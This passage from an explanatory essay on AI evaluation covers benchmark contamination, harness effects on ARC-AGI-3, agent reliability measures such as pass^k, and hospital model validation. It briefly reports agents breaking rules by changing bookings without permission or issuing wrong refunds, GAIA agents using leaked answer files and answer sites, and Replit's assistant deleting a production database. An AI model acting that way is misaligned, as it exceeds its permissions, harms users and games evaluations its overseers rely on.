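In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One problem was to make a program that draws diagrams of code use type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the request, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. One of these came from a repair that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the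 description mentioned only one of them. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

Faulty tests lower scores. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6% on the full set of 500. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress may reflect this ceiling. The engineers looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests would be concentrated, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Across the full set, at least 16.4% of the problems are faulty.

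Contamination raises scores, and it probably helps most on the faulty problems, because a model that has memorized the original fix also has the names that the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which is correct. This is a form of look-ahead bias, similar to testing a model on forecasting market prices it has already memorized.

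Together, the two faults can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. A model that solved all 418 of the remaining problems and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. A model that solved only 390 of the 418, but had memorized enough to pass 31 of the faulty ones, would score 84.2%. This is a practical concern because the six-point rise before the audit amounts to only 30 problems.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 was given each problem and its original repair, and had 15 turns to draw out details without revealing too much. All three models reproduced specific material from at least some problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact lines of the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This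 is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so the audit can't be used to estimate s or how many points contamination added.

OpenAI recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Questioned in the same way, models showed fewer and milder signs of remembering this test, and none reproduced a complete fix. But the part OpenAI reports results on is also public, so it will probably become contaminated in time.

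Keeping a test's tasks private helps avoid contamination but prevents outside scrutiny. For a test called GDPval, OpenAI has professionals write tasks from their own fields in private and trained reviewers grade the results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on an internal successor to GDPval with projects from consulting, finance and design. Contamination is less likely to explain that gain than a gain on SWE-bench Verified. However, OpenAI both wrote the test and sells the model, and outsiders can't check the test for faults like those that remained in SWE-bench Verified after a first review by three engineers per problem.

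### Coding problems newer than the model

SWE-bench-Live is a version of the coding test SWE-bench. Its maintainers keep adding new problems, so some problems postdate any given model. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) cite success rates of about 77% on SWE-bench in February 2026 and 36% on SWE-bench-Live, and take the difference as a sign of contamination and weak robustness.

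The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion. The two figures come from different sources, and Raj and colleagues don't show that the models, the software, or the difficulty of the problems were the same. If engineers have checked the newer problems less, unfair tests could account for part of the 41-point difference.

A better comparison would use two models and two sets of problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recent model solves 80% of problems from 2024, which may have been in its training data, and 60% of problems from 2026, which can't have been. An older model, trained before 2024, solves 50% and 40%. Both sets were new to the older model, so its 10-point drop reflects difficulty. If the harder problems lowered every model's score by the same number of points, the other 10 points of the recent model's drop would be due to contamination. If the drop from difficulty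 were instead equal on the probit scale used for the image tests, it would account for only 8 points of the recent model's drop, leaving 12 for contamination. Either way, the raw gap of 20 points would overstate the effect of contamination by more than half.

### Medical exams in Persian

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a specialist subject in a less common language, and included a check by date. Its 20,785 multiple-choice questions come from 14 years of Iran's national exams for doctors entering specialist training. The study gave 41 models a test set of 5,236 of these questions, both in Persian and in English translation. Results for seven of the models are below.

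| Model | Persian | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Meditron3 (8B) | 38.7% | 50.0% |
| Dorna 2 (8B) | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| PersianMind | 24.2% | 25.2% |

The two large open models scored 5 to 6 points lower in Persian than in English, and the two 8-billion-parameter models scored 11 to 16 points lower, while the two strongest commercial models scored slightly higher in Persian. PersianMind scored at chance level in both languages. The English scores are probably a little too low, because Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the English translations and even a good translation loses some detail. If translation lowered the open models' scores about as much as it seems to have lowered GPT-4.1's, their true drop in Persian is a few points larger than the table shows.

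Developers had trained Meditron3 further on medicine and Dorna 2 further on Persian, but both did much worse than general models. A hospital in Tehran therefore could not have chosen well by looking for a "medical" or "Persian" label. The gap doesn't show that specialised training is useless, since Llama 3.1 in the table is about fifty times the size of either model.

Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues also report that models answered 3% to 10% of the questions correctly in Persian but not in English, which they attribute to local medical practice and cultural cues lost in translation. Guessing could produce figures of this size. A model that guesses among four options in each language has a ¼ × ¾, or about 19%, chance of being right in Persian and wrong in English. If it guessed on a fifth of the questions, it would get nearly 4% right only in Persian, and if it guessed on half, it would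 get 9%. Some of the questions surely depend on Iranian practice, such as which drugs are available, but the percentage doesn't measure how many.

Most of the questions were probably new to the models. The exams came from official PDF files, and a web search for a few dozen questions found hardly any copies. The models were also about as accurate on the 2023 and 2024 exams, which most of them could not have seen, as on earlier ones. This is evidence against contamination, but it is not conclusive, because easier exams in those years could have hidden the effect. Difficulty does seem to vary, since scores dipped on the 2020 and 2021 exams, which the researchers attributed to harder questions during the pandemic.

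The study therefore gives little sign that these models' medical scores depended on memorised exams. But most of the diseases and drugs also appear in English textbooks, so the content was more familiar than the language and wording. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the drop in scores for Persian may be smaller in current ones.

### Games with unknown rules

Invented environments go further, because the model has to discover the rules itself. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI tests. The first two versions, from 2019 and 2025, consist of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official test puzzles were private and different from one another, so a model couldn't just remember the answers.

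The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, argues that this protection failed. A developer can have a model invent more puzzles of the same type, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. Millions of such puzzles would cover the possible rules so densely that a private puzzle would hardly be new. As evidence, the foundation cites a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC puzzles. This shows that the model was familiar with the puzzles, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity. CLIP's success with new sketches had a similar explanation.

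ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid games that resembled existing ones or each other. Only 25 games are public. The 55 used to score commercial models are harder and were designed to use different mechanics.

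Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed the first time they played. When it says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that someone solved each one, but a typical person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the easier public games.

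The score depends on how quickly a player learns as well as on whether it wins. For each completed level,

level score = (h/m)²

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful human needed and m is the number that the model needed. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and the scoring caps the credit for beating the human.

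Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March release, scored 0.50% in the foundation's revised figures from April 2026. If every game had five levels, a model could score about that much by completing the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed and nothing else. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory of the game.

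### Two scores for the same model

Before each move, a reasoning model produces reasoning that the user doesn't see. OpenAI found that ARC's software discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced a long history with a summary. On the public games, these changes raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, released before Astra, from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

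ARC Prize's second set of software, the Provider Adapter, makes the same two changes. ARC Prize tested Astra with both sets at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard software, where the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to put its working into its visible replies, which the standard software keeps.

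The 37-point gap between the best scores comes from testing a single model under different conditions. Keeping the working and summarising the history are general features, so the gap doesn't come from hints about the games. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a program with built-in strategies, which researchers had built around a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

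The standard score is better for comparing developers, since every model plays under the same conditions, but the adapter score better reflects what the model can do in OpenAI's own products, which keep the working and summarise the history. A company that connects Astra to its own software might unknowingly discard the working and get results closer to the lower score. OpenAI says it had already traced surprisingly low scores on another public test to the same cause.

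Mixing the two conditions exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard software. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain and came from the model. The headline is therefore also too strong in crediting the software and not the model, since better memory alone raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, on easier games.

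The software may also have caused some of the models' failure at launch in March. But even if a score of 0.50% had tripled, as Sol's score did with OpenAI's settings, it would have reached only 1.5%.

### The claim that models cannot handle novelty

In March 2026, the low scores seemed to support the argument in *ARC-AGI-3* that language models could reason well only in domains their training had covered. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, concluded that even systems good at static puzzles lacked the ability to learn on their own, which it considered central to human intelligence.

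Astra's results refute the claim in its general form. On the private games, with the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Random play could not produce that result, because the designers required that it win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. Even the standard score of 62.7% is too high for a system that can't learn unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize found that the model devised a compact shorthand during the game and used it in its notes to describe objects, rules and plans. In a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the model a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments.

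A narrower version of the claim still holds. Astra came out months after the public games, so its developers could have trained it on similar ones, and ARC Prize doesn't address in its report whether they did. ARC Prize had also tested earlier OpenAI models on the same private games through OpenAI's servers, which created a small risk that the games leaked. The foundation's example from Gemini shows how practice with a format can make a new puzzle more familiar. Training on similar games would probably not teach a model the rules of each private game, but it could teach what such games tend to involve, such as keys that move an object or levels that build on earlier ones. ARC Prize adds that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

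Later results haven't settled the question. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report from November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the first score of 100% and that users complained of faults in the model. A perfect score would be a large advance if the model used the standard software, but a gain of only 0.1 points if it used the adapter. It also leaves no room to measure further progress on these games.

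Experiments suggest that less capable models still benefit from help with organising their work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with one instruction changed so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, without giving any advice about the game. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The extra turns used more computation, which may account for some of the gain.

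Rodionov also used a set of invented mazes to test whether practice helps. Agents either started on a maze immediately or first worked through seven tutorial mazes. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents based on GPT-5.5 at both levels of reasoning effort. They helped agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower of two levels, but had small and mixed effects at the higher one. Giving a model examples to prepare it for a new setting can therefore make it perform worse, so users have reason to check that the examples help.

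## Repeated runs of AI agents

Two agents can have the same average accuracy but differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, while another always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both are 90% accurate. But if each agent attempts every task eight times, the first will succeed on all eight attempts for only about 43% of the tasks (0.9⁸), and the second for 90%.

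The measure that separates them is pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If p is an agent's success rate on a particular task, then

pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

For an agent with accuracy a, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a. It is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task, and highest when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The similar-looking pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, ranks the two agents in the opposite order, because the first agent will almost certainly solve any task at least once in eight attempts.

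Which agent is more useful depends on whether its user can check the work and try again. A programmer with good automatic tests should prefer the first agent, since she can rerun it until the tests pass. An airline can't process the same refund eight times and choose the best result, so it should prefer the second agent, once it knows which requests to send to its staff.

τ-bench (2024) introduced pass^k for agents, using a test in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records in a company's database. According to the essay *Build for reliability*, the best agents succeeded on fewer than half of the retail tasks in a single run, and on fewer than a quarter when they had to succeed in all eight runs.

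A more recent figure comes from Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. It ran 18 models five times each on routine business tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs, and about 60% on the most generous scoring. Toloka compares this to a coin flip, but GPT-5.5 seems to have failed mostly at the same tasks each time. An agent with a 60% chance on every task would solve only about 8% of them in all five runs. Since GPT-5.5's accuracy was at most about 60%, it succeeded in no more than about one run in six on the tasks that it did not always solve.

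### Why runs differ

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token in its reply. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, yet identical requests often produce different replies.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of additions inside a model can change with how many other users' requests the hardware is processing at the time. The effect is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on that choice, so two runs can produce increasingly different replies.

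Agents magnify small differences between runs because they act on what they write. An agent that words a web search slightly differently may open a different page, find a different figure and make a different plan. Its environment may also vary, since search results change from day to day and the simulated customers in τ-bench may not say the same thing in every conversation. Many reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature, so their replies keep some deliberate randomness.

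A fixed classifier has little of this problem. It computes one score for an X-ray and compares it with a threshold. Rounding might change the score's sixth decimal place, but that matters only for a patient whose score is almost exactly at the threshold. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds disagreed with one another, but a hospital installs only one copy, and its pass^k is almost equal to its accuracy because it gives nearly the same score every time it is run on the same image. Running it again therefore doesn't help catch errors, but the hospital can expect an error it has already found to recur on the same image.

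### The Princeton measurements

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of the problem. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way each time, robustness that it copes with changed conditions, predictability that it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and safety that its failures do limited harm. They divided these into twelve measures. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

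The agents attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves searching the web, reading files and writing code. The researchers planned to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also had GPT-4o write five rephrasings of each request, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of data, for example by writing times as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

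The table gives the range of scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Each agent's score is its average over GAIA and τ-bench, and the best possible score is 1.

| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
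| | Same cost, time and effort | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Changed data formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Rephrased requests | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| | Telling successes from failures (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | Both combined (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Runs without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
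| | Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

All 15 agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Variation in order matters to anyone who audits an agent's work, though it does no harm by itself if the answer is right. Cost, time and effort were harder to predict. Their score of 0.70 means that the standard deviation across runs was, on average, 36% of the mean. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of solving each task.

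GPT-4o also judged whether the agents had broken rules, such as a ban on changing a booking without permission. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Many of the severity scores are based on only a few violations.

### The formula for consistency

The first version of the study scored outcome consistency with a formula that did not work as intended. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its K runs on a task. As Princeton's *Methodology* gives it, the score was

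consistency = 1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

where s² is the sample variance of the outcomes, with any negative score raised to zero. The aim was to measure how much an agent's results varied, given how often it succeeded. But when each outcome is either a success or a failure, the success rate fixes the variance completely:

s² = p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1)

With five runs, the ratio is 5/4 for every task with mixed results, so every such task scored zero, whether the agent succeeded twice or four times. Tasks with five successes or five failures scored 1. The average score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result.

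Published scores from that version confirm this. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.538 (14 of 26 tasks), and its *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.423 (11 of 26). The 30% to 75% range that the researchers first announced has the same meaning.

Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version uses

consistency = (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task now scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. Princeton attributes the original fault to the factor K/(K − 1), but removing that factor alone would have left the ratio at exactly 1, and the score at zero, for every mixed task. The new formula fixes this by dividing by ¼, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, instead of by p(1 − p).

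The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but it would average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three, because a few runs often agree by luck. Some of the newest results seem to come from only three runs per task. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs for each of the 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. With three runs, every mixed task scores 1/9, so the formula again can't distinguish between them.

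### What the consistency score leaves out

The same arithmetic gives the number of tasks GPT-5.5 solved every time. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allows a comparison with GPT-5.5's predecessor, whose accuracy also fits three runs per task. The three rows of task counts below follow from the two models' accuracy and consistency scores.

| τ-bench, 26 tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
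|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks solved every time | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never solved | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.872 | 1.000 |

Outcome consistency hardly changed between the two models, yet pass^3 rose from about half of the tasks to about 70%. An agent that always fails a task gets the same consistency score as one that always solves it, so moving from one to the other doesn't raise the score. For the same reason, the least accurate agent on the dashboard, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, has a consistency score of 0.80, while GPT-5.5 averages 0.71 over the two tests.

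Rabanser and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failures are easier to manage, since a company can find them, fix them or route those tasks to people. That is true, but an airline would still much rather have GPT-5.5 than GPT-5.2. Consistency scores are informative only alongside accuracy, and pass^k combines the two in a form that is easier to interpret.

Results on GAIA better support the claim that consistency has improved slowly. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. GPT-5.5 was 62.8% accurate, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, and its outcome consistency works out at about 0.59. This implies that two runs of the same task had different outcomes between a quarter and a third of the time. GAIA tasks are more open-ended than changing an airline booking, so a small early difference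 between runs can grow larger.

### Tool failures and rephrased requests

Most agents lost little or no accuracy when their tools failed, but the test was mild. The software gave each tool call a 20% chance of going wrong. In the code printed in the paper, it then retried a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults would have survived all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would have received an error on about 2% of its calls. An agent that made ten calls would have had a 19% chance of meeting any error. A score near 1 therefore shows that agents can get past an occasional failure, but not that they could cope with frequent ones.

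Rephrasing requests lowered agents' performance more than technical faults did. At the median score of 0.87, an agent that solves 70% of tasks as first worded would solve about 61% of the rephrased versions. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents cope with technical faults but do worse when requests are reworded, though this is less surprising given that the faults were rare. The result is also consistent with simpler tests, in which language models were sensitive to prompt format.

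Some of the rephrasings changed the task itself. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census. A rephrased version states that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Another asks for the population of "the capital city where eiffel tower is". Changes like these could raise or lower the score. Several models lost more on GAIA than on τ-bench, possibly because a misread research question can start an entirely different search, while an airline agent that misreads a request still has only a few possible actions.

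### Whether agents know when they have failed

Unpredictable failures would do less damage if agents could flag them, but even a well-calibrated agent may not be able to. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is how often the agent was more confident after a success than after a failure, with 0.5 being chance.

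Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Part of the improvement may be a side effect of accuracy. If an agent always states 95% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% raises its calibration score from 0.65 to 0.85, even though its confidence still doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. GPT-5.5's calibration score on τ-bench was 16 points higher than GPT-5.2's, and its accuracy was 19 points higher, so greater accuracy could account for the whole gain. But accuracy can't explain every case, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, and a more accurate version that stated the same confidence would have been worse calibrated.

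Agents have become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has an average AUROC of just 0.54. If a company's staff reviewed the fifth of that agent's work in which it was least confident, they would catch little more than a fifth of the failures. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.720 on τ-bench is more useful, but it is based on 16 failed runs across seven or eight tasks.

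Rabanser and colleagues obtained these figures by asking each agent to rate its own work from 0 to 100. A second model that reviewed the whole record might do better. They chose self-assessment because most customers can't see inside a commercial model, and a reviewing model adds cost and delay.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

A faulty test can make a good agent look unreliable. A separate team found errors, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

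The faulty tasks lowered scores substantially. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives an accuracy of 51.6% on the full set, compared with 67.7% on the verified tasks. If the scores on the 26 sound tasks were the same both times, the model passed only 34% of runs on the faulty ones. Calibration was 0.676 on the full set and 0.810 on the verified tasks. An agent that solves a problem correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably make the agents more consistent, so bad grading is not the main reason their results vary between runs.

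GAIA had the opposite fault, as Princeton researchers found three ways their own test software helped agents find the answers. The agent's folder contained a file with the correct answer, the names of other folders revealed that the task came from GAIA, and agents with web access sometimes went straight to sites that host the answers. The researchers closed all three routes for the final version. They also fixed bugs that had held agents back, including one that made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Early and late GAIA results are therefore hard to compare, since closing the routes would lower scores and fixing the bugs would raise them.

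### Longer tasks

GAIA and τ-bench give little evidence of how agents perform on work that takes a person a whole day. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures performance by the length of the task. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter.

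Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. If its 50% horizon is ten hours, its 80% horizon is 3.2 hours and its 99% horizon is only nine minutes. The 80% and 99% horizons are even shorter if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, because the agent will then fail some of the short ones too. A manager who hears that an agent can do ten-hour tasks could easily overestimate how much work it can do without supervision.

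Like accuracy, the horizon doesn't measure how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. A 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks could mean that the agent solves every task on half of its attempts, or half of the tasks on every attempt. An 80% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent will succeed at a given task in four runs out of five.

Horizon estimates also become unstable as models improve, because a model that completes nearly every task leaves only a few long ones to determine the estimate. If the estimate depended on ten 16-hour tasks, the 50% horizon under the simple model would be 16 hours with five successes and 31 hours with seven, so two more successes would almost double it. The 80% horizon is usually steadier because it falls among shorter tasks, which are cheaper to collect and so more numerous.

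### Whether high accuracy would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so reliability still needs separate measures. They accept that these measures would be unnecessary for an agent that always succeeded, since it would also be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence.

Consistency affects pass^k much less as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, pass^8 can be anything from 43% to 90%, depending on consistency. At 99% the range is 92% to 99%, and at 99.9% it is less than a percentage point wide. For someone who delegates a few tasks a week and looks over the results, consistency may well be a minor issue at 99% accuracy.

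If an agent working alone handled 10,000 calls a day for an airline with 99.9% accuracy, it would still fail about ten times a day, and the harm would depend on what the failures were. Accuracy falls by the same amount whether an agent misnames a folder or deletes a production database, as Replit's coding assistant did. In *New Paper*, their article about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents acting alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate problem. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

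The dashboard supports the reply more strongly than the researchers do. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. More accurate agents are generally more reliable, even on measures meant to be independent of accuracy. The finding that reliability "lags" is hard to interpret because the two scores use different scales. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. Most agents keep over 80% of their accuracy when conditions change, so the robustness part of the score had little room to rise.

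Measuring reliability separately from accuracy matters most where the two are least correlated. The three most accurate agents would look almost identical to a buyer who compared only their accuracy (79.0%, 79.1% and 80.0%), but their scores for repeating the same order of actions range from 0.63 to 0.78, and their AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.66.

Rabanser and colleagues note that if the trend in their reliability score continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Their newest results, from models released by May 2026, don't test this expectation, because none of those models is accurate enough to show what happens near the top of the scale.

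## Validation of predictive models in hospitals

The tests of agents and exam questions used tasks researchers had written. Hospitals, by contrast, record what happened to each patient, so anyone with access to the records can compare a model's predictions with the outcomes. Most models tested this way are much simpler than an agent and output a single risk score.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

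In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The networks scored an AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance) on held-out images from these two sources but 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

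Another network correctly identified the hospital system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the hospital system was nearly enough to do well on the held-out test, since a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any signs of disease, would have had an AUROC of 0.86. When the researchers resampled the data to make pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, scores rose on the held-out images but not on the images from Indiana.

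The same problem appeared in models that detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many developers took X-rays of Covid patients from one public collection and X-rays of other people from a different one. DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks trained this way did much worse on images from other hospitals and relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how patients were positioned. That same year, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of Covid models for chest imaging and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of young children as their examples of patients without Covid, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

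These are clear cases of shortcuts, but most of the models never reached patients. The Epic sepsis model did.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Many US hospitals keep their records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it several times an hour. Epic built the model from records at three healthcare organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

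*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

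Much of the drop from Epic's figures probably came from a change in what counted as a correct prediction, rather than from a failure to transfer to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, describes two problems with how Epic defined sepsis in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently and which are a poor guide to who had the disease. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. Singh and his colleagues disagreed with this definition, but he did not think that Epic had made an error in its own analysis.

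### Alerts that followed the doctors

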